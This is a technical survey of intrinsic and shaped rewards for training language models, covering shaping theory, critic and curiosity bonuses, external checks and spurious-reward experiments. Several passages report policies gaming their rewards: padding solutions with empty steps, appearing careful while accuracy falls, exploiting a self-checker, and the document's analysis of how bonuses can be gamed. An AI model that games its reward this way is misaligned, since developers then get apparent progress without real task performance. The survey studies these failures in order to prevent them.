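*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an early example of a reward producing unintended behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, a program riding a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point and received the reward again on every lap.

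Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The developer gives every state a score $\Phi$, called a potential, and the bonus for a step is the change in that score. A rider who circles back then loses whatever the outward half of the lap earned. In text generation, the bonus for token $t$ is $\Phi(x, y_{1:t}) - \Phi(x, y_{1:t-1})$. In the sum over a whole output, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

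$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(x, y_{1:t}) - \Phi(x, y_{1:t-1})\big] = \Phi(x, y) - \Phi(x, \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty text. The starting score $\Phi(x,\varnothing)$ is the same for every output, so it can't affect which one is best. The final score can. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting of later rewards, the worthless ending wins by 1,000 to 110. The remedy is to set the potential of every finished output to zero. All outputs for an input then lose the same constant, and the best policy stays the best.

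This end condition matters more for text than for bicycles. A text only grows, so a generator never returns to an earlier state, and any fixed per-token bonus is the change in some potential, namely the running total of the bonuses so far. Taking differences therefore rules nothing out by itself. What protects the goal is that the last token takes back everything the earlier tokens earned. (SURF's step differences keep the final score, because there the score is the goal.)

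Suppose a customer asks whether a closed café is open. The task reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, and each welcoming word adds a bonus of 0.5.

| Reply | Task reward | Ordinary bonus for each word | Total | Shaped bonus for each word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are closed" | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| "Yes, please come" | 0 | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5, +0.5, −1 | 0 |

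With the ordinary bonus, the best policy sends the customer to a locked door. Shaping gives the same bonus for the first two words but subtracts it at the third, so the correct reply earns the highest total reward.

A bonus that cancels out can still speed up learning. Some policy-gradient methods credit each token with the rewards from that token onwards. With the weight $\lambda$ included, shaping changes this credit to

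$$R(x,y) - \lambda\,\Phi(x, y_{1:t-1})$$

The potential acts as a baseline for how promising the text already was. If it predicts the final reward well, a token gets credit only for improving on the text before it, and the updates are less noisy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves a related result for algorithms that learn the value of each action: shaping has the same effect as starting from better estimates. In standard GRPO, however, all tokens share one advantage based on the output's total reward. Shaping shifts every total in the group by the same constant, which is removed when the group mean is subtracted, so shaping has no effect.

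Intrinsic rewards often come from the model being trained, so the potential changes along with the policy. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply then. The cancellation still holds within each output if a single version of $\Phi$ scores all of it and the finished text gets a potential of zero. Grześ likewise argues that setting the final potential to zero works for changing potentials.

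### A critic that marks passages

In RELC, Cao and colleagues used a language model as a critic instead of using shaping. The critic picks out the good and bad passages in a finished output. Tokens in good passages get +1, those in bad passages −1, and all others 0. The critic's prompt contains a task description, a few worked examples and, optionally, the task reward the output received.

In one of the paper's examples, a film review that should be positive praises the visuals but criticizes the story. A sentiment classifier gives the whole review −2. The critic marks "breathtaking visuals" as good and "story falls flat" as bad. With the weight of 0.2 used for this task, each of the two good words gets +0.2 and each of the three bad words gets −0.2, and the −2 is still applied at the end.

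The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO compares outputs in a group. In one setting, GPT-3.5 acted as critic for the much weaker GPT-2 Large. In the other, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 critiqued its own outputs. The critic's weights stayed fixed in both settings.

| Policy and critic | Measure | Task reward only | With critic |
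|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, GPT-3.5 | Positive continuations of negative prompts | 54.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, GPT-3.5 | Prompts with a toxic continuation among 25 samples | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 Large, GPT-3.5 | Preference score for summaries of Reddit posts | 3.25 | 3.88 |
| Llama 2, itself | Prompts with a toxic continuation among 25 samples | 12.5% | 3.7% |

The comparison is fairer than many because Cao and colleagues trained their own PPO baseline. On the sentiment task, an earlier published PPO baseline reached only 43.1%, so better baseline training raised the score about twice as much as adding the critic did. For summaries, the preference score comes from the same reward model that supplied the task reward, but five human raters also preferred the new summaries, especially for factual accuracy. The new summaries had a lower ROUGE-1 score, at 29.3 against 30.8.

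With the critic, the policy needed fewer samples to reach a given score on all three tasks. In the Llama 2 toxicity experiment it also needed less computation, even including the critic's. The gain disappeared when the intrinsic rewards were assigned to random tokens at about the same rate, so density alone doesn't explain the improvement. The critic probably also contributed knowledge, since on toxicity its rewards alone beat the task reward alone. No run gave the critic's rewards as a single sum at the end, which would have separated the effect of their timing from that of their content.

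The stronger critic did not clearly outperform self-critique. The rate of toxic prompts fell by 69% with GPT-3.5 as the critic and by 71% with Llama 2 critiquing itself, though the two policies started from very different rates. A 7-billion-parameter model can easily recognize insults, even if it sometimes writes them. Cao and colleagues expect problems on harder tasks, where even strong models struggle to give useful feedback on intermediate steps. They also expect problems as the policy improves while the critic stays the same.

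RELC doesn't subtract the intrinsic rewards at the end, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. At a weight of 0.2, ten words of praise add 2 points, enough to cancel the film review's score of −2.

Dense rewards of this kind predate capable critics. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model without paired examples to rewrite sentences in another style, such as turning "the pizza was rather bland" into praise. Token rewards were built from scores for style, content and fluency, weighted 2, 1 and 0.5. Words that carry the style, identified by a style classifier's attention weights, earned the classifier's probability for the target style minus 0.5. The other words earned a content score for matching short word sequences in the source. All words earned a fluency score equal to their probability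 under a language model. If the classifier was 90% sure that the new sentence was positive, a style word such as "delicious" would earn 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 for style.

The alternative at the time was the roll-out strategy, which estimates a token's value by completing the partial sentence and scoring the result. On restaurant and business reviews, training with dense rewards peaked after 25,000 outputs, compared with 74,000 for roll-outs. Human raters gave 48% of the dense-reward model's outputs high marks for style, content and fluency together, against 29% for roll-outs and 24% for the starting model. The methods differed in more than reward timing, because the roll-out version applied the content score to style words too, which penalized changes the task required. Upadhyay and colleagues also credited each token only with its own reward, not with bonuses from later tokens, which weakens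 the incentive to pad the text.

### Bonuses for novelty

Some developers add an intrinsic reward to encourage exploration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tends to make a model's outputs more alike, and a policy that always tries the same approach can't discover a better one. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapted the curiosity reward from earlier reinforcement-learning research to this setting. A small network takes a vector representing the text so far and the chosen token, and predicts the vector for the text with that token added. The bonus depends on the size of the error:

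$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the policy's most likely token} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{\phi}_{t+1}$ is the predicted vector and $\phi_{t+1}$ the actual one. The network keeps learning during training, so a continuation that was once surprising becomes predictable and its bonus shrinks. About a fifth of tokens qualified for a bonus.

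The table gives the results for summaries of Reddit posts. Diversity is the share of distinct word sequences among ten outputs for the same post, and quality is the reward model's score.

| Model | Diversity before RLHF | After RLHF | With curiosity | Quality after RLHF | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
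| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The curiosity reward recovered between 8% and 51% of the diversity that RLHF had removed, without lowering measured quality. The same reward model was used for training and for measuring quality, but GPT-4 also gave all four curiosity-trained models slightly higher scores on a separate set of conversation questions. Restricting the bonus to less likely tokens matters, because when every token could earn it, Gemma-2B's quality fell from 0.95 to 0.88 and diversity hardly changed.

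A model can also earn a novelty bonus by writing nonsense, since incoherent text is hard to predict. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) raises this problem, and *PPO-HSC* (2026) responds by pairing novelty with a measure of plausibility. Others use the task reward as the safeguard. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) scores an answer by the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens, as judged by a frozen copy of the starting model. The program standardizes this score among the correct answers to a question, limits it to between −2 and 2, and calls the result $z$. The reward is

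$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, z\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$$

where the last factor is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any $\alpha$ below 0.5 keeps the dullest correct answer above every wrong one.

*ExTra* (2026) instead measures novelty by meaning, comparing an embedding of each new answer with those of earlier answers to the same question. Again, only correct answers earn the bonus. *ExTra* adds the bonus after GRPO has standardized the task rewards, because adding it earlier would change the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the weight of the task reward. *SuS* (Kashirskiy and Makarov, 2026) gives a bonus for outcomes that are unexpected given the model's current strategy. In mathematics, it reports improvements over baseline methods of 17.4% with one attempt per problem and 26.4% with five.

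### How a policy collects the easy parts

The main objection to weighted sums is that each part pays separately. A policy can increase its total through whichever part is easiest, even if it does the task less well. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this happening to a 4-billion-parameter model that searched for evidence and then answered questions. Its reward had five parts:

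$$r = F_1 + w_g\, g - w_c\, c - w_d\, d - w_a\, a$$

$F_1$, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the known one, is the only term that needs a known answer. The grounding score $g$ measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. The other terms penalize the number of searches ($c$), duplicate searches ($d$) and malformed searches ($a$).

After 500 updates, the model answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. After 1,000, it had learned to appear careful, with its training reward up to about 0.50 and its grounding score up to about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Outputs then grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed at update 1,302. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again by update 1,416. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain because many of the project's early tests used only about 36 questions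 per dataset, but a drop is consistent with the later collapse.

If the bonuses are bounded and their weights are small enough, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, so Verma's claim that changing the weights only moves the problem is slightly too strong. But small weights don't help on questions the model always gets wrong, because only the bonuses vary between its answers.

Bonuses that accumulate are even worse. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded correct answers to math problems and added a score for each step of the solution. The scores came from a model trained to recognize correct steps, so they weren't label-free, but adding them up created the same weakness. The policy began to pad its solutions with steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. One such step, "nothing", scored 0.13, so eight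 of them earned as much as a correct answer if the two rewards were weighted equally. One padded solution scored 146 in total. The trained model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

Extra rewards can also fail to help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried a wide range of step rewards, including verdicts from a language-model judge and scores based on entropy, with three sizes of model on two datasets. None gave a useful learning signal.

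### Gates, fading bonuses and shaping

Verma's own answer was to make the bonuses depend on correctness. With $A$ for the four other terms combined and $\sigma$ for the function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, the new reward is

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A$$

Suppose good research habits are worth $A = 0.6$. Under the old sum, a completely wrong answer with those habits scored 0.6. With the gate, it scores 0, a half-right answer scores 0.69, and a perfect one scores 1.44. The practical advantage of a smooth gate is that partly correct answers still get some credit for good habits. Verma recommends it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy gradients never differentiate the reward.

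The evidence for the gate is mixed. In later comparisons, a model trained without it did worse but didn't collapse, while one whose gate had a constant weight did worst of the versions that kept the bonuses. Training on $F_1$ alone did collapse after about 600 updates, with the model making repeated pointless searches, which supports adding bonuses of some kind. Verma acknowledges that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the bonuses disappear, just when the task reward is sparsest and the bonuses would help most. Novelty bonuses reserved for correct answers have the same limit.

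Another option is to use the bonus early and then reduce its weight to zero, so that training ends on the task reward alone. A curiosity bonus partly shrinks on its own as the predictor improves. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that most current methods keep the weight fixed and suggests adaptive schedules as a possible improvement. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on code, switching abruptly from self-certainty to real tests performed about as well in the end as using tests throughout. Fading out the bonus doesn't undo bad behavior the policy has already learned. If the policy has stopped producing correct answers by the time the bonus ends, a sparse task reward provides little signal for relearning them.

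Shaping avoids both problems in principle, since it can reward partial progress on a question the model has never answered correctly without changing the goal. Gao and colleagues borrowed part of this idea. One of their fixes rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so the total can't keep growing as the solution gets longer. Another subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so with a threshold of 0.9 the "nothing" step would receive a reward of -0.77. Both fixes stabilized training. But full shaping wouldn't work for Sun and colleagues, who want more varied outputs than the reward model alone would produce. Shaping their curiosity bonus would cancel out that preference.

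*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested full shaping in dialogues where two models must agree on a plan while each knows facts the other doesn't. After each turn, the program prompts the model in training for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and checks that plan in two versions of the scenario that differ in one private fact. The potential rises when the plan fits its own version, and rises further when the plan from the other version would not fit. The potential is zero at the start and end, so shaping doesn't change each conversation's total reward.

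After 384 training conversations per method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained using PPO with shaping succeeded on 28.3% of 240 test tasks. That was eight more tasks than PPO without shaping (25.0%). GRPO reached 26.3%, and the model scored 20.4% before training. The potential also relies on rules that use both participants' private facts, so the result is stronger evidence for shaping than for intrinsic rewards.

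## Keeping the source of reward outside the model

A combined reward still includes a task reward, and most task rewards depend on labels. Some researchers accept that labels are running short but object to using a model's own confidence, votes or verdicts instead. They base the reward on something that training can't change, such as an existing book, the source sentence of a translation, or the result of running a program.

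He et al. argue in detail for external rewards in their March 2026 paper. They proved that training on a reward computed from the model's own state ends up sharpening its existing preferences, and they argue that such a reward is therefore limited by what the model already knows. If a model wrongly believes that a certain chemical reaction gives off heat, rewarding its confidence or the agreement among its answers strengthens the error, whereas a chemistry textbook or a simulation could correct it. Text and computation are also plentiful, so the supply of external reward can grow without more human labelling.

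They also argue that a compiler is more reliable than a reward computed from the policy's probabilities, because the compiler's rules stay the same as the policy is updated. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly argues that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

An outside reward changes the evidence for choosing among the outputs a policy has sampled, but a policy-gradient update can still reinforce or discourage only those outputs.

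### Rewards from existing human text

Any text provides a supply of small prediction problems whose answers are already on the page. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, stop a text partway through and have the model reason in writing before it predicts what comes next. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction matches the start of the real continuation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

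where a match must also end at the boundary of a token. In one of their examples, the text breaks off after "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size".

A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was trained on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a smaller model could easily predict. The table shows the percentage of tokens predicted correctly in held-out text of the same kind.

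| Model | Easy tokens | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The trained model beat direct prediction by three or four points. Most of its improvement over the middle row probably came from learning an unfamiliar task, since the starting model did far worse when it reasoned first.

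The effect on 200 ordinary questions with known answers is more informative. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, while standard next-token training on the same text cut it to 10.7%. Written solutions rarely contain the long trial-and-error reasoning this model relies on, so training it to imitate them may have stopped it from reasoning that way. The model kept reasoning that way when training used the text only to check its predictions.

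Dong and colleagues present the method as a way to learn from web text in general, but their data consisted of expert solutions to hard problems. The method also takes a lot of compute. A thousand updates, each with 256 positions and eight attempts per position, require about two million chains of reasoning to learn from about as many tokens as two novels contain.

Exact matching also brings back the old bias toward common wording. A model that continues the physics sentence with "magnitude" instead of "size" gets no reward. Over many texts, the policy with the highest expected reward always predicts the most common continuation, however close the alternatives are. *RLP* (2025) instead uses a dense reward, which He and colleagues describe as the information that the model's reasoning adds to its prediction of the next token. Reasoning can then earn partial credit for making the actual next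 word more likely.

For stories, Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, reward a plan for its effect on a whole chapter. The policy receives a sketch of a novel, a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It writes a detailed plan $a$. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how well it can predict the author's real chapter $y$ from the story information $x$, with and without the plan:

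$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is lower when the text is easier to predict. The reward is 0 if the improvement $I$ is below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to below 1%, 0.9 from 1% to below 2%, and 1 at 2% or more. A plan that lowers perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8 improves it by 1.7%, so its reward is 0.9. A plan that only repeats the synopsis should get little reward, because the synopsis is part of $x$ in both measurements.

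Gurung and Lapata trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22 recent novels. Before training, its plans made the real chapters very slightly harder to predict. Afterwards, the average improvement in perplexity ranged from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction. These changes are small, but people with creative-writing jobs had an estimated 76.5% probability of preferring a chapter based on the trained model's plan to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% probability of preferring it to one based on the untrained model's plan. Each comparison rests on only 20 judgements, so the second result is weak. The improvement $I$ had a correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences.

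Fine-tuning directly on the novels did much worse. The resulting chapters were repetitive, and readers preferred them to the untrained model's only about 15% of the time. As with the mathematics solutions, the text was more useful for checking the model's reasoning than for imitation, though 22 books is very little to fine-tune on.

The reward still relies on a single reference, the author's chapter. A plan for a different but equally good chapter earns no reward if it doesn't make the real one easier to predict. The synopsis reduces this problem by narrowing the range of possible chapters. The bias may also not matter much yet, because readers in early tests almost always preferred the real chapters to the model's, so favouring the author's choices meant favouring better writing. It would matter more if the model's own ideas were as good as the author's. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for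 Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses the task, rightly calls the reward a proxy.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, extended the approach to general writing requests. They call their reward intrinsic because it uses the model's own probabilities. But these are the probabilities of a reference answer, which makes it a task reward by the usual definition. For each of 16 samples, the reward for writing is

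$$r = 0.3\, r_{\text{rank}} + 0.7 \tanh(n/2)$$

where $r_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of the other samples that make the reference less likely than this one does. The number $n$ counts the steps at which the model reconsiders, using words such as "wait" or "but", and the reference becomes more likely as a result.

The second term does not penalize steps that make the reference less likely, so a chain of reasoning can repeatedly lower and raise that likelihood and get credit for each increase, much like the simulated bicycle that circled its starting point. A chain with four such increases and the lowest rank receives 0.67, more than the 0.62 for a chain with one real insight and the highest rank. When Jiang and colleagues trained on the second term alone, the model scored 68.56 on a creative-writing benchmark, down from 71.92 before reinforcement learning.

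Qwen3-8B trained with the full reward scored 72.89 on that benchmark, up from 65.25 for the original model. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on 20,000 reasoning traces produced with a larger model. On a separate test of open-ended generation, reinforcement learning added about eight points, but the reported standard deviations there are around ten. Training with a rubric-based reward gave lower scores than the full reward on both tests (71.47 on creative writing). Language models graded all of these results.

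### Rewards for recovering the input

Translation offers a check that needs no reference. If a French sentence keeps the meaning of its English source, a second model should be able to translate it back. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned this into a reward for a translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$:

$$r = \alpha \log p_{\text{LM}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{back}}(x \mid y)$$

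The first term is the translation's log-probability under a frozen language model of the target language, which measures how naturally it reads. The second is the log-probability that the reverse translator assigns to the original sentence. The two translators train together and alternate which one translates first.

Xia and colleagues started from models trained on a tenth of 12 million sentence pairs, then gradually replaced the pairs with untranslated text. French-to-English BLEU rose from 22.27 to 27.50, about the same as the 27.49 of a model trained with supervision on all the pairs. English-to-French BLEU rose from 25.32 to 28.73, a little below the 29.92 from full supervision. Another method, which trained on machine-generated sentence pairs, gained at most one point in either direction.

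A reconstruction reward can favor copying the source sentence over translating it, because an unchanged sentence is the easiest to recover. Suppose a natural French translation has a log-probability of −50 under the language model and −20 for recovering the English. Copying the English sentence might score −150 and −5. With Xia and colleagues' language-model weight of $\alpha = 0.005$, the translation gets a reward of −20.2 and the copy −5.7. The weight would have to be above about 0.13 for the translation to score higher. Copying apparently didn't become common in their experiments, presumably because both models had first been trained on real translations and rarely produced copies to reinforce.

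A subtler version of the problem is that reconstruction favours literal translations. A good French equivalent of "it's raining cats and dogs" is "il pleut des cordes" (literally "it's raining ropes"), which may be translated back as "it's pouring", while a word-for-word version that no French speaker would use comes back intact. Reconstruction also does little to discourage additions, since a false detail in a translation or summary needn't make the original harder to recover.

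Most tasks can't be reversed at all. If a box holds three red balls and five blue ones, the total is eight, but "eight" is the answer to countless other questions. She, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *DuPO*, hide only part of the input. Given the total and the number of red balls, the model has to work out the number of blue ones. With $x_u$ for the hidden part and $\hat{x}_u$ for the reconstruction, the reward is

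$$r \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(x_u,\, \hat{x}_u)}$$

where $d$ measures the difference between them and $\lambda$ sets how steeply the reward falls. For mathematics, $d$ depends only on whether the two numbers are equal. If the model had multiplied and answered 15, the reverse question would give 12 blue balls, and the mismatch would lower the reward. A model that makes the same mistake in both directions would escape the check, however.

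For translation, She and colleagues compare the reconstructed text with the source using BLEU. In their example of how this can go wrong, a correct German translation of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" might come back with "fast" in place of "quick". By the standard formula, that one synonym lowers the BLEU score from 100 to 75. The score is still biased towards particular words, but they are now the words of the source sentence instead of those of a reference translation.

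The method nevertheless improved a strong 7-billion-parameter translation model. Across 756 language pairs, BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.3 and COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, from 87.0 to 89.1. The experiments did use some human translations, in the form of 7,000 parallel sentences from the development portion of the dataset that supplied the test. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose by an average of 6.4 points.

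### Checks that are cheaper than answers

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a formula for an integral can take real ingenuity, while a program can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. A proof that took years to find may take the proof assistant Lean seconds to verify. If $V$ is such a checking program, the reward is simply

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(x,y) \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

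Running code can even create the problems. When a program runs on a given input, its output is a correct answer that nobody had to write. He et al. cite Absolute Zero, which trains a model on such tasks with no human-written problems or solutions.

He and colleagues argue that such checkers stay equally reliable as a model's outputs become more sophisticated. That holds for Lean, as long as the formal statement expresses what people meant to prove. It is less true of software tests, which cover only some of the possible cases. A stronger policy may be better at finding programs that pass the tests but fail on other cases.

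### Countdown and the model as its own checker

In their main experiment on outside rewards, He and colleagues replaced the checking program with the model itself. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 72, one solution is (25 − 7) × 4. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operators and five ways to place brackets), but checking an expression takes one calculation.

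The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and kept 1,000 for validation. The model wrote an expression and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether it followed the rules and reached the target. Its verdict of true or false was the reward. An ordinary program calculated the correct verdict, which served as the reward in a comparison run and as a measure of the model's accuracy as a checker. (One sentence in the paper could mean that the program scored every version. But the reward's accuracy changed during training, which makes sense only if the model's verdicts were the reward.)

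Both models reached higher accuracy with this method than with a confidence reward. Around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the checker. The accuracy of the verdicts then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

A checker can be more than 50% accurate and still be useless for training. If the policy solves 60% of its puzzles, a checker that approves every attempt is right 60% of the time, but it gives every attempt the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. The continued rise in solved puzzles is therefore better evidence than accuracy above 50% that the verdicts were useful.

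The wording of the checking prompt determined whether the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned. It did not learn with a prompt that only listed four conditions for the expression to meet. It did learn with a stricter prompt that also told it to act as a strict verifier, reject anything that wasn't arithmetic and not look for a solution of its own. A version of the same model already trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts. Its accuracy started above 60%, higher than the base model ever reached, and finished above 80%.

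He and colleagues count this as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. Whether (25 − 7) × 4 equals 72 doesn't depend on the model, but the model's verdict, unlike a compiler's, comes from weights that training keeps changing and depends on the wording of a prompt. By the usual definition, this is an intrinsic reward on a task where the model's judgement happens to be good. The other methods also differ in how much of the reward comes from a model.

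| Reward | What training can't change | What a model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, next token | The real continuation | Nothing |
| Gurung and Lapata, next chapter | The author's chapter | Its probability, from a frozen copy |
| Jiang and colleagues, writing | The reference answer | Its probability |
| Xia and colleagues, translation | The source sentence | A reverse translation model that also trains, and a frozen language model |
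| She and colleagues, hidden part | Part of the input | The reconstruction |
| Tests or a proof assistant | The checking program | Nothing |
| He and colleagues, Countdown | The rules and the target | The whole verdict |

The Countdown result has little practical use, because a short program can check answers to the puzzle perfectly. It would be useful if it carried over to tasks where checking is easy for a language model but hard to program, such as confirming that a summary mentions every decision in a set of minutes. A result on one puzzle can't show that it does, and arithmetic has a clear answer that a model can work out step by step, which many of those tasks lack.

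Style and taste are even harder to check. A program can confirm that a sonnet has 14 lines or that an essay stays within its word limit, but not that either is worth reading. Judging a story may be easier than writing one, but there is no cheap way to settle disagreements between readers. A developer who wants an outside reward for fiction must either use existing human writing, which biases the reward towards what one author happened to do, or go back to paying people for their opinions. The story and writing experiments faced the same problem in measuring success. Gurung and Lapata paid readers, while Jiang and colleagues used language-model judges, even though they had designed their reward to avoid such judges' biases.

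## Whether the gains come from the reward or from sharpening the model

Scores can rise after training even if the reward taught the model nothing. A model that solves a problem in 40% of its attempts already has a correct solution among its likely outputs, and training can raise that rate just by sharpening the model, which means moving probability onto the outputs that were already most likely. If sharpening explains most of the gains from intrinsic rewards, a reward that contains no information should do nearly as well as a carefully designed one. Several teams have tested this by using a constant or a coin toss as the reward.

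### A constant reward in translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, started with a German-English system that scored 30.31 BLEU. Reinforcement learning with a BLEU reward raised the score to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, and the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward can change a model because REINFORCE without a baseline makes whatever it samples more likely. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Training samples the likely word nine times out of ten, which slightly widens the gap between the two words' logits. One time in ten, it samples the other word, which narrows the gap by nine times as much. The two effects cancel over many samples from the same context, but training a translation system rarely repeats a context more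 than a few times. In most contexts, the likely word therefore becomes likelier, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect.

They also found that an informative reward had trouble promoting unlikely words. In simulations with realistic starting probabilities, the best word became the most likely within 100,000 updates only if it had started as the second most likely. In the real system, when the model's first choice differed from the reference word, the reference word was outside the model's top three about half the time.

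Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the model had little left to learn from the reward in this setting because it had already trained on the same data. They ran reinforcement learning on TED talks with two starting models, one already trained on such talks and the other trained only on a different collection. The table shows BLEU scores.

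| Training | Model that knew the talks | Model new to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar text, no reward improved translations by much more than half a point. On unfamiliar text, the BLEU reward improved them by up to 6.7 points, while the constant reward didn't improve them at all, even though it concentrated the model's probability more than any other reward did. Sharpening alone therefore doesn't improve translations. However, the BLEU reward relies on human references, so its gains don't show how much a model can learn from an intrinsic reward.

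### Random and incorrect rewards in mathematics

GRPO learns nothing from a constant reward, so the equivalent test uses a random reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model solved 49.4% of MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
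| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Heads in a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The agreement reward gained only 5.7 points more than the coin toss. With only the starting model for comparison, all 27.1 points would have looked like a benefit of voting.

These results depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one, whereas OLMo2-7B made substantial gains only with correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on ten models and found that, with few exceptions, it helped only the Qwen models. (Intuitor did help an OLMo-2 model, however.)

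Part of the explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is that it often writes Python code in its answers, although it can't run the code and has to make up the output. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with almost any of the rewards, over 90% contained code. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score to 64.4% without further training. Code can't be the whole explanation, since the incorrect reward worked just as well on MATH500 when it was given only to answers without Python.

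The starting score was also low for reasons unrelated to ability. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the same team, a prompt of irrelevant text raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with the coin-toss reward did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with worked examples before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

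### Why a coin toss can help

When a coin toss decides the reward, the penalized answers are as likely to be right as the rewarded ones. GRPO pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so the fact that most rewarded answers are right can't alone explain why a random reward helps.

Shao and colleagues proposed that the improvement comes from clipping, which usually stops rewarding the model for raising a token's probability more than 20% above its starting value. A token at 0.5 can therefore reach 0.6, while one at 0.01 stops at 0.012. This could favor the model's existing habits, such as writing code. When the team turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared and results varied randomly from run to run.

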